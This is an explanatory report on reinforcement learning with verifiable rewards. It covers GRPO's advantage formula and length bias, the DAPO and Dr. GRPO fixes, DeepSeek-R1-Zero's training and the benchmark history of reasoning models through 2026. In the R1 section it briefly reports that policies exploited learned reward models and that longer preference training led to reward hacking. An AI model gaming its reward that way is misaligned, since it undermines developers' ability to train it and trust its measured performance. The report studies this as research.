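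This works better than it sounds, because comparing rollouts within a group partly separates helpful steps from harmful ones. Suppose a particular mistake occurs in one of the two correct rollouts and in five of the six wrong ones. Ignoring differences in length and context, its net push is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so the mistake becomes less likely. Text that is equally common in both, such as a restatement of the problem, gets a net push of about zero. But if the mistake occurs in one correct rollout and only two wrong ones, the sum is +0.58 and training reinforces it, because it appears in a larger share of passes than of failures. Over many groups, steps that tend to ruin the answer become less likely, but a bad argument that rarely affects the final number can persist indefinitely.

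*RL in Name Only?* (2025) uses the uniform advantage to argue that GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards amounts to weighted supervised learning, in which the model is trained to imitate correct rollouts and to make wrong ones less likely. *STaR* only trained the model to imitate correct rollouts.

Credit can also be assigned to individual tokens or steps. PPO's value model was meant to supply a separate advantage for each token, and according to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), GRPO differs from PPO only in how it computes the advantage. Shao and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO in which a process reward model scores every step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps, so an error lowers the advantages of tokens in that step and earlier ones, but not in later ones. This version beat the outcome-only one in their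 tests on a small model, but it needs a learned judge of steps, with the risks that brings.

### Why the reasoning gets longer

Responses usually get longer during this kind of training, often by a lot. One reason is that longer reasoning helps. A policy that sometimes checks its work will pass more often when it does, and when it passes, every token of the checking gets a positive advantage. Yu and colleagues saw almost no checking of earlier steps at the start of training and plenty of it later, including solutions that stopped to rethink a geometric angle. They suggest that longer outputs also leave more room for complex reasoning to appear by chance, which training can then reinforce. According to Lambert, the growth in length correlates strongly with better performance, whereas earlier training on human preferences made answers longer for little gain.

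Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced the other reason to the formula's division by |oᵢ|, the rollout's length in tokens. In the group with two passes, a wrong rollout of 1,000 tokens and a wrong rollout of 4,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58. After the division, each token gets a push of −0.00058 in the short rollout and −0.00014 in the long one. The long failure receives about a quarter of the penalty per token, so the policy shifts towards long failures. Among correct rollouts, the division favours short ones. On hard problems, where most rollouts fail, the pressure towards length should be stronger.

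Liu and colleagues tested this by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH problems, once with ordinary GRPO and once with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"). Responses got longer under both as the reward rose, but after the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under ordinary GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on test problems. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, first trained on extra mathematical text, behaved similarly. So the ordinary GRPO formula seems to account for much of the growth that comes without better results, and for much of the length of wrong answers, but not for the initial growth. Both models are small, and the formula's share of the growth could differ in large ones.

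Other training runs support the view that some growth is real. In *MechVQA* (2026), which trained a model to answer questions about mechanical drawings, responses lengthened as accuracy rose, even though the GRPO runs averaged over tokens rather than over responses. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the software company JetBrains, describes a more awkward case. One version of the model was supposed to answer briefly, without a separate reasoning section, but during training it began to reason in the answer itself, with strings of "wait" and second thoughts. This happened although the loss was not divided by response length. The developers then cut the reward for correct answers that contained many such words. Near the end of training, maths rollouts averaged 7.3 of these words without the penalty and 0.6 with it.

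The bias also predates GRPO. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Several early reports of reasoning that "emerged" with longer outputs used those programs. Longer reasoning with more self-correction isn't always better, either. Liu and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known model trained with verifiable rewards, responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

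*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct rollouts with training on only wrong ones. The length bias could easily have distorted this comparison, but the accuracy results followed the same pattern with the unbiased formula. This gives some reassurance about results from before the correction.

Responses eventually grow to the maximum length. A rollout that hits the limit has no final answer and fails, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Yu and colleagues found that leaving such rollouts out of the update made training more stable. They then added a gradual penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. The evidence on leaving out rollouts that hit the limit is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that it helps when the limit is short but not when it is long,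 and *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports no consistent improvement. *Ministral 3* (2026) raised the limit instead, from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens.

### What DAPO and Dr. GRPO change

Dr. GRPO removes the divisions by response length and by the group's standard deviation from the formula. In the group with two passes, the advantages become +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each fail.

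The case against dividing by the standard deviation is less clear than the case against dividing by length. Liu and colleagues say the division creates a difficulty bias by giving extra weight to problems that the policy nearly always or almost never solves. By Bay and Yearick's formula, an even split of successes and failures moves the model 1.5 times as strongly as one success in eight if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and 2.3 times as strongly if it doesn't. For a set of 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates, they calculate that the division raises extreme problems' share of the training signal from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. Without it, the algorithm maximises average accuracy, which is a good reason to call the extra weight a bias. But a developer may want more effort on hard problems. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, ordinary GRPO raised the success rate on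 the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation represented each problem as a single adjustable probability, so the result may not carry over to language models.

DAPO, short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, keeps the standard deviation but changes more of the surrounding machinery. Yu and colleagues developed it after plain GRPO took a 32-billion-parameter model to only 30 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent from the same base model. They made their changes one after another:

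| Change | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Leave out rollouts that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Add the gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Replace groups that all pass or all fail | 50 |

The order affects these figures, so the last change isn't necessarily worth 8 points on its own.

The higher clipping limit addresses an imbalance between common and rare tokens. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping sets in, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which a probability can never reach. Ordinary clipping therefore holds back unusual choices while letting likely ones become near certain, and this contributes to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.2 and raises the upper one to 0.28, so the rare token can rise to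 0.0128 instead of 0.012. This small difference compounds because the limit applies afresh to each batch. After ten batches at the limit, the token would be at about 0.12 instead of 0.06.

DAPO addresses the length problem by weighting all tokens equally. It adds up the token terms for a whole group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. Yu and colleagues noticed that very long rollouts often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO barely penalised. The change raised the score by only one point, but they report that it made training more stable.

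Both variants also drop the drift penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is meant to keep a policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier isn't limited to such a region. This overstates the accuracy of verifiers, which often make mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of answers. The penalty probably also protects skills that the reward doesn't measure, as the *Tülu 3* experiments suggested. Yu and colleagues argue, more practically, that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

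### Which versions developers use in 2026

Most reports from 2026 still name GRPO, but few use the original formula. *Mellum2* makes several changes that it calls standard in recent open systems. It weights all tokens equally, uses DAPO's clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28, discards groups with identical rewards, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, which differs from subtracting the group mean only by a constant factor. It also sets the drift penalty to zero and reports that large open systems have converged on leaving it out. *Olmo 3* adopted nearly the same changes in December 2025.

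Developers give different reasons for dropping the drift penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) dropped it to speed up improvement, while *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and maths problems, dropped it to save memory, because the reference model did not fit on the team's two processors. *TEMPO* (2026) keeps a small penalty, with β = 0.05, because early experiments without enough restraint collapsed into a narrow range of outputs. There is less agreement about the standard deviation, which *Aryabhata 2* leaves out and *GLM-5* keeps.

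IcePop, the newest common addition, deals with a problem that neither DAPO nor Dr. GRPO addressed. Developers generate rollouts with fast inference software and compute updates with separate training software, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The gap is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different subnetworks. IcePop compares the two probabilities and ignores tokens for which they differ too much. In *Mellum2*, it drops tokens for which the ratio of the two probabilities is outside the range from 0.5 to 5. *GLM-5* and *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a model that reads text in images, also use it. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that DAPO itself became unstable on large mixture-of-experts models, and its developers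 added a limit for tokens whose probability had changed abnormally between the old and new policies.

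## What did training on checkable tasks achieve, and when was its "golden era"?

The record begins on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the reasoning model o1. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, or 9.3 percent according to the announcement's appendix. o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt per problem. Its score rose to 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93 percent when a learned scoring function chose the answer from 1,000 attempts. A score of 93 percent is about 14 of the 15 questions on one exam, enough to place among the top 500 students in the United States.

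In simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, GPT-4o scored 51 percent and o1 scored 77 percent, better than the PhD-level experts OpenAI had recruited for the test. Human raters also compared GPT-4o's replies to open-ended requests with those of o1-preview, an early version of o1. They preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for coding, maths and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

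o1's gains were concentrated in maths and code, as one would expect from RLVR, but OpenAI did not describe the reward. It attributed the improvement to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm and reported that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use RLVR successfully, though for o1 this is an informed inference.

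A side experiment in the same announcement suggests how much a good checker could help. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose which to submit using the public tests, tests the model had written and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile, whereas choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362, above the gold medal threshold, which shows that the model could already write many of the programs it needed but the system could not reliably identify them.

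### R1-Zero, the cleanest case

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a full training recipe four months after o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, is close to a pure test of verifiable rewards. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Developers usually train a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, with no advice on how to reason.

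The reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

- The accuracy reward came from answer comparison for maths problems and from test cases for programming problems.
- The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning inside the required tags.

R1-Zero was trained without a learned reward model for either final answers or individual steps. Guo and colleagues had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining a reward model to keep up would have required more computation and complicated the pipeline. Their later experience with the second model, R1, supports the concern about exploitation. They used learned reward models to score R1's helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on the preference scores could lead to reward hacking. The rule-based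 run that produced R1-Zero lasted 10,400 steps, but the two runs differed in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Each of those steps used 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The algorithm was GRPO with a very weak penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. The team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed drift but did not keep the policy close to the base model for long.

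R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with one attempt per problem, and reached 86.7 percent when the most common of 16 answers was graded. Part of the rise was a jump after step 8,200, when the team raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. These figures come from the paper's revised version, and Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* article also gives 77.9 percent. The first version, from January 2025, gave 71.0 percent instead of 77.9, so both numbers are in circulation.

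The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model reconsidered its work. In the best-known example, an intermediate version stopped while solving an equation with nested square roots and wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here." Guo and colleagues present this as a sign that the model was developing its own strategies, although Liu and colleagues' results cast doubt on how much the self-reflection helped.

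The team used only reinforcement learning with these two rules to get from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, so the cause of the gain is unusually clear. That training built on what the base model had learned in pretraining, which included a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages used in pretraining contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly picked up some of those models' knowledge.

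### From R1-Zero to R1 and its successors

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, its text was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and answering general questions. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model through several alternating rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning. The next table compares both models with OpenAI's.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
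|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH (500 problems for DeepSeek) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,673 | 1,444 | 2,029 |

Small differences between the OpenAI and DeepSeek columns mean little. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, advises treating comparisons between laboratories as "directional at best", because each laboratory uses its own prompts, software and token limits.

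The extra training stages that R1 had over R1-Zero added only two points on AIME and lowered its GPQA Diamond score by four. Training with simple rules had already produced nearly all of the improvement in competition maths. The extra stages mostly helped with other tasks, including programming contests. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges replies to general requests, they raised the score from 24.7 to 87.6.

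R1's intermediate versions show that a high score can come partly from imitation. The base model reached 59.0 percent on AIME 2024 after being trained to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and reinforcement learning then took it to 74.0 percent. This matters for many later models because some developers skipped large-scale reinforcement learning and trained on the written-out reasoning of a model that had already been through it, a shortcut called distillation. Verifiable rewards contributed to those models indirectly.

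The gains were largest where checking was fast enough to do millions of times. Tests for realistic software engineering tasks take a long time to run, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and Guo and colleagues report no large improvement on them over the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

R1 mattered as much for its openness as for its scores. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who calls it "quite influential" on work in the field during 2025. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from that year, starting with R1. Of these, 24 came with published weights, and ten also came with all or most of the training data. One of the earliest, Open-Reasoner-Zero, appeared on 31 March, about ten weeks after R1, and was a fully open replication of reinforcement learning from a base model. These projects,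 together with runs such as DAPO's, make it very hard to argue that the gains depended on something OpenAI or DeepSeek had not disclosed.

### Harder tests and open problems

Far less is public about how the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 were trained, so it is harder to tell how much training on checkable tasks contributed to their performance. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, the successor to o1, had scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Earlier models had scored about 2 percent. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the test, measured only about 10 percent for the version of o3 released the following April.

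Scores then rose faster than almost anyone had forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. In August 2025 he had predicted 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts from the same panel. For the same date, he had predicted 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, and models reached 53 percent a year early. A program can check the answers in both tests, so the results are consistent with verifiable rewards driving the progress, but they don't establish it, because developers also improved pretraining and let their models use more computation to answer questions.

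Unlike automatically graded tests, the International Mathematical Olympiad requires contestants to write complete proofs, which human judges mark. AlphaProof and its companion system scored 28 of 42 points in 2024. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 in 2025, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and an OpenAI model also reached the gold medal standard that year. Neither 2025 model matched the five human contestants who got full marks.

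In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced the first perfect scores by AI systems at the olympiad, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*Наздогнав людей*, 2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores. Xiaohongshu said that its model worked without human help and that the olympiad's organisers graded its solutions. Deedy Das, an American investor, then gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that each scored 42 points.

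It is unclear how much of this came from verifiable rewards. Comparing final answers doesn't reward a complete proof, so the olympiad systems probably also needed a way to grade proofs, such as the formal proof checking that AlphaProof used or a learned judge of written proofs. Much of the skill gained from training on final answers may still have carried over to proofs.

Models made similar progress in software. In 2026, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI described MirrorCode, a test in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run on any input, and its version must produce exactly the same output. The task is fully checkable because the model can compare its output with the original's any number of times. Models rebuilt a text-formatting program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses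 would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. At the time they could not finish the hardest programs, of around 100,000 lines, though he thought more computation might be enough.

By the autumn of 2026, models were solving problems that had no answer key because nobody knew the answer. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger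 solution on 20 November.

That same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no version in ordinary prose. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's, and several independent checkers had accepted the argument. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the result depends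 only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The program's check established that the finished proof was correct, but not how Claude had learned to find it, so the check alone doesn't establish that training on verifiable rewards was responsible. Human guidance also played a part. Alpöge spent months directing repeated work by the model, whereas most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, a contrast that *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) credits to Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*. Some of the skill of the models behind the autumn 2026 results plausibly came from reinforcement learning with proof checking, of the kind AlphaProof used, but that remains a guess.

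### Dating the "golden era"

"Golden era" is an informal label for this period, with no agreed definition and no known author. Lambert's history of model evaluation is the closest thing to a published chronology. It has a "reasoning and tools" era from 2024 to 2026, which follows periods when developers worked on chat and then on a wider range of skills, and precedes the present focus on agents that carry out professional work. Lambert argues that the popular tests of each era reflect what developers were training for.

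In this era, training and tests shared grading methods as well as subjects. R1-Zero's accuracy reward compared a number with an answer key, as AIME grading does. Contest programming used test cases for both training and evaluation. Lambert mentions a public hub of more than 2,500 checkable environments, including AIME, that developers can use to train or evaluate a model.

The period was golden because checkable tasks left models plenty of room to improve, which made them useful for both testing and training. When OpenAI announced o1, GPT-4o was failing about nine in ten AIME problems, so even large improvements showed up clearly in the score. DeepSeek-V3-Base started training at 15.6 percent on problems of that kind, so it failed most of the time but succeeded often enough to give GRPO something to reinforce. September 2024 is therefore a sensible starting date, although the method is older,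 as *STaR* shows, and some of its tests were already too easy by then. OpenAI moved to AIME because the best models did so well on GSM8K and MATH that those tests no longer separated them.

The end is harder to date because models approached the top scores on different tests at different times. Scores on AIME 2024 rose from about 10 percent to about 80 in the four months between o1 and R1. GPQA Diamond, released in late 2023, lasted until the winter of 2025, according to Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team. In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week and differed so little on the main benchmarks that, in Lambert's view, the scores gave no basis for choosing between them. FrontierMath lasted longest among the well-known mathematics tests. Lambert puts the practical ceiling of most tests at 90 to 95 percent because some of their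 answer keys are wrong, so a score of 94 percent leaves almost no further improvement to measure.

On this evidence, the golden era ran from September 2024 to roughly the start of 2026 for most of its tests, and to September 2026 at the latest. It ended because scores on the tests had little room left to rise. Ability had not declined, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026.

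Burnham has used a similar phrase more hopefully about the present, saying on an Epoch AI podcast in 2026 that he would "almost say we're living through a golden age of benchmarking". He argued that people can learn much more from testing capable models than they could from testing weak ones, even if each test now costs more and stops being useful sooner. His own team's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved research questions, each chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. Under his definition, the golden age lasts as long as people can find tasks that they want done and that models still fail.

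## Why was progress so fast on these tasks?

Programs could check answers to maths problems long before o1. GSM8K came with an answer key in 2021, and *STaR* used answer keys for training a year later. Easy checking may explain why models improved faster at competition maths than at writing essays, but it can't explain why the improvement took off in late 2024. By then, base models had become much better, and developers had begun to scale up reinforcement learning from a very small budget. Some of the speed may also come from a close match between what developers trained on and what the tests measured.

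### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. Solving a sudoku takes a lot of trial and error, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Other tasks take about as much effort to check as to solve. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means doing the addition again. Some tasks are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

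People can make answers easier to check by doing some work in advance. Once somebody has solved a competition problem and recorded the answer, a program can grade any number of attempts with very little computation. A good set of tests does the same for a programming problem.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

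1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: a system can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to a single problem.

Competition maths meets the first three conditions easily and the fourth fairly well, though checkers sometimes reject correct answers. It fails the fifth, because a reward of 0 or 1 can't rank two correct solutions, or two wrong ones. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks fail it too, but replies that averaging the scores over many examples gives a smooth measure of how good a model is. The average still doesn't rank the solutions to one problem. GRPO works without such a ranking as long as each group contains both passes and failures, so the fifth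 condition looks helpful rather than necessary. It would help most on problems where every attempt fails, because a graded score could still separate a near miss from nonsense.

Wei's example of a task that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Each valid arrangement can be scored by the size of the outer hexagon, and a slightly smaller one is slightly better. Google has used AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and scores large numbers of candidate solutions, on this problem.

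The evidence for the law is fairly thin. Wei notes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But he also says that a benchmark would be hard to popularize without the first four conditions, so his sample contains almost no hard-to-check tasks for comparison. A better test would be an easy-to-check task on which progress has been slow.

### The cost of another attempt

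In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models were improving so much more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary websites and applications) than at maths and code. The outcome of a computer-use task is easy to check, since the item someone wanted from a shop either got ordered or didn't. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had told Patel in an earlier interview that he had expected models to be a little better at computer use by then, though he called the delay a temporary lapse.

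Patel argues that fast progress also requires a task to be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that behaves consistently and can be reset. For a coding task, they can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and have each one build the same missing feature. They can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

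Most maths problems need no simulated environment, whereas developers training agents to use websites may have to build copies of them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI in early 2026, report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued Perplexity over its shopping tool. A basic copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of the messaging application Slack. Another complained that many of these copies are buggy and useless.

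Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had made a similar point in November 2025. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that a training environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that a model can make many attempts; and rewardable by some automated process. Wei's conditions of speed and scalability concern checking an attempt, while Karpathy's first two concern making one. That difference matters for computer use, where making an attempt takes much more resources than checking it.

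Repetition matters because current models need a huge number of attempts to learn, such as the 5.3 million rollouts used to train R1-Zero. Patel argues that this need will limit models in many other areas. Nobody can replay an election or a court case a thousand times to find out which decision changed the result, and the result may take months or years to arrive.

Computer use is a good counterexample to a simple reading of verifier's law, but it doesn't prove that too little repetition is what slows progress. Patel also mentions that models see much less good visual material in pretraining and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Either could slow progress even if perfect simulators were freely available. Software engineering tasks avoid both problems because they consist of text, yet DeepSeek reports that slow tests still held R1 back on them. This is only one company's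 account of one model, but it suggests that a reliable check isn't enough if each attempt takes too long.

### Base models that sometimes succeed

Repeated attempts at a task don't help if they all fail, because GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run that trained for 156 steps on a task the model never solved. The reward stayed at zero throughout, a problem that was already clear by step 5, and began to rise only after the team switched to an easier task. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

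A more sophisticated algorithm doesn't necessarily help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a star-shaped map, with ten branches of ten points each, and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never succeeded, and its success rate was still zero after training with Dr. GRPO or with any of three methods that add features such as credit for individual steps or encouragement to vary the attempts. When they mixed in an equal number of smaller maps, with five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the large ones too. But the easy problems had to be the right kind. With two-branch maps in the mix, the model often tried only two branches before answering, which was too few for a map with ten.

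Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much initial success is enough. They trained tiny models from scratch on text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures the better bet is to switch to a hammer. Because they wrote all the pretraining games themselves, they could control how rarely the base model switched. If one rollout makes the switch and wins with probability p, then a group of N rollouts contains at least one such success with probability

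1 − (1 − p)^N.

Adding this up over every group in a planned run gives the expected number of successful groups. A run's chance of learning to switch was about one in ten with 10 expected successful groups, one in two with 35, and nine in ten with 80. Results were nearly always all or nothing. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine puzzle rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some.

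Whether an action is too rare to learn depends on the budget. When the switch appeared in only one of 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining games, every run on the normal budget failed, and training made the switch even rarer. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs succeeded.

The threshold of 35 comes from models with about 10 million parameters and changes with the training recipe, so there is no reason to expect the same number for a large model. But rough arithmetic shows how much the base model's success rate matters. R1-Zero's training used about 333,000 groups of 16 rollouts. If the base model solved each problem once in 1,000 attempts, a run of that size would produce more than 5,000 successful groups at that starting rate. At once in a billion attempts, it would probably produce none. DeepSeek-V3-Base's success rate on AIME problems was far above both. Guo and colleagues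 similarly write that the base model could already produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

If the base model is weak, training can also settle on a faulty method. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that this can happen when the faulty method sometimes reaches the right answer and the base model rarely uses the correct method. With a better base model, the same training converges on the correct method.

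Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that better base models gain more from the same training. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gave a 30-billion-parameter model a small, medium or large amount of extra pretraining on code. Each version then went through a short round of imitation training and an identical reinforcement learning run. The better a version was at predicting code beforehand, the higher its reward after a fixed number of steps. The comparison covers only three versions of one model, but it is unusually well controlled.

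Comparisons between published models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists DeepSeek's AIME 2024 results for R1-Zero-style training from two base models. The model trained from a Qwen base with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0 percent, and the one trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 71.0 percent (the figure in the first version of the R1 paper). Size can't fully explain the difference, since a Xiaomi model with only 7 billion parameters reached 56.4 percent from Xiaomi's own base model, though with a different training recipe.

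A small experiment from 2026 suggests how the earlier improvement could have gone unnoticed. A researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment in which two programs debate which digit an image shows by revealing its pixels to a judge. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but models had been meeting more of the researcher's 14 requirements for a correct reproduction since GPT-3.5. With a pass-or-fail reward, the early models would have had almost nothing to learn from, and the task might have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. The experiment covered one task with three attempts per model, and some of the later models had already been through reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

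### A very small budget to start from

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the jump from GPT-4o to o1 to a new method rather than to much more training computation. Developers could then scale the method up unusually fast because they had used so little computation on it. *How far can reasoning models scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 cost about $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pretraining its base model. That reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation roughly tenfold between o1 and o3.

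In January 2025, in an essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was "enough to get huge gains". A company that already spends hundreds of millions on training can make several such tenfold increases in quick succession, but only until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of its training budget. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it goes from R1's level to 10²⁶ operations in about nine months. Epoch AI expected growth to then slow to the rate for training as a whole, around fourfold a year, probably by 2026.

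Later figures suggest that some developers did catch up roughly on that schedule. The table compares the computation spent on reinforcement learning with that spent on pretraining.

| Model | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | less than 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | less than 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | roughly equal |
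| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | more than 100%, counting all post-training |

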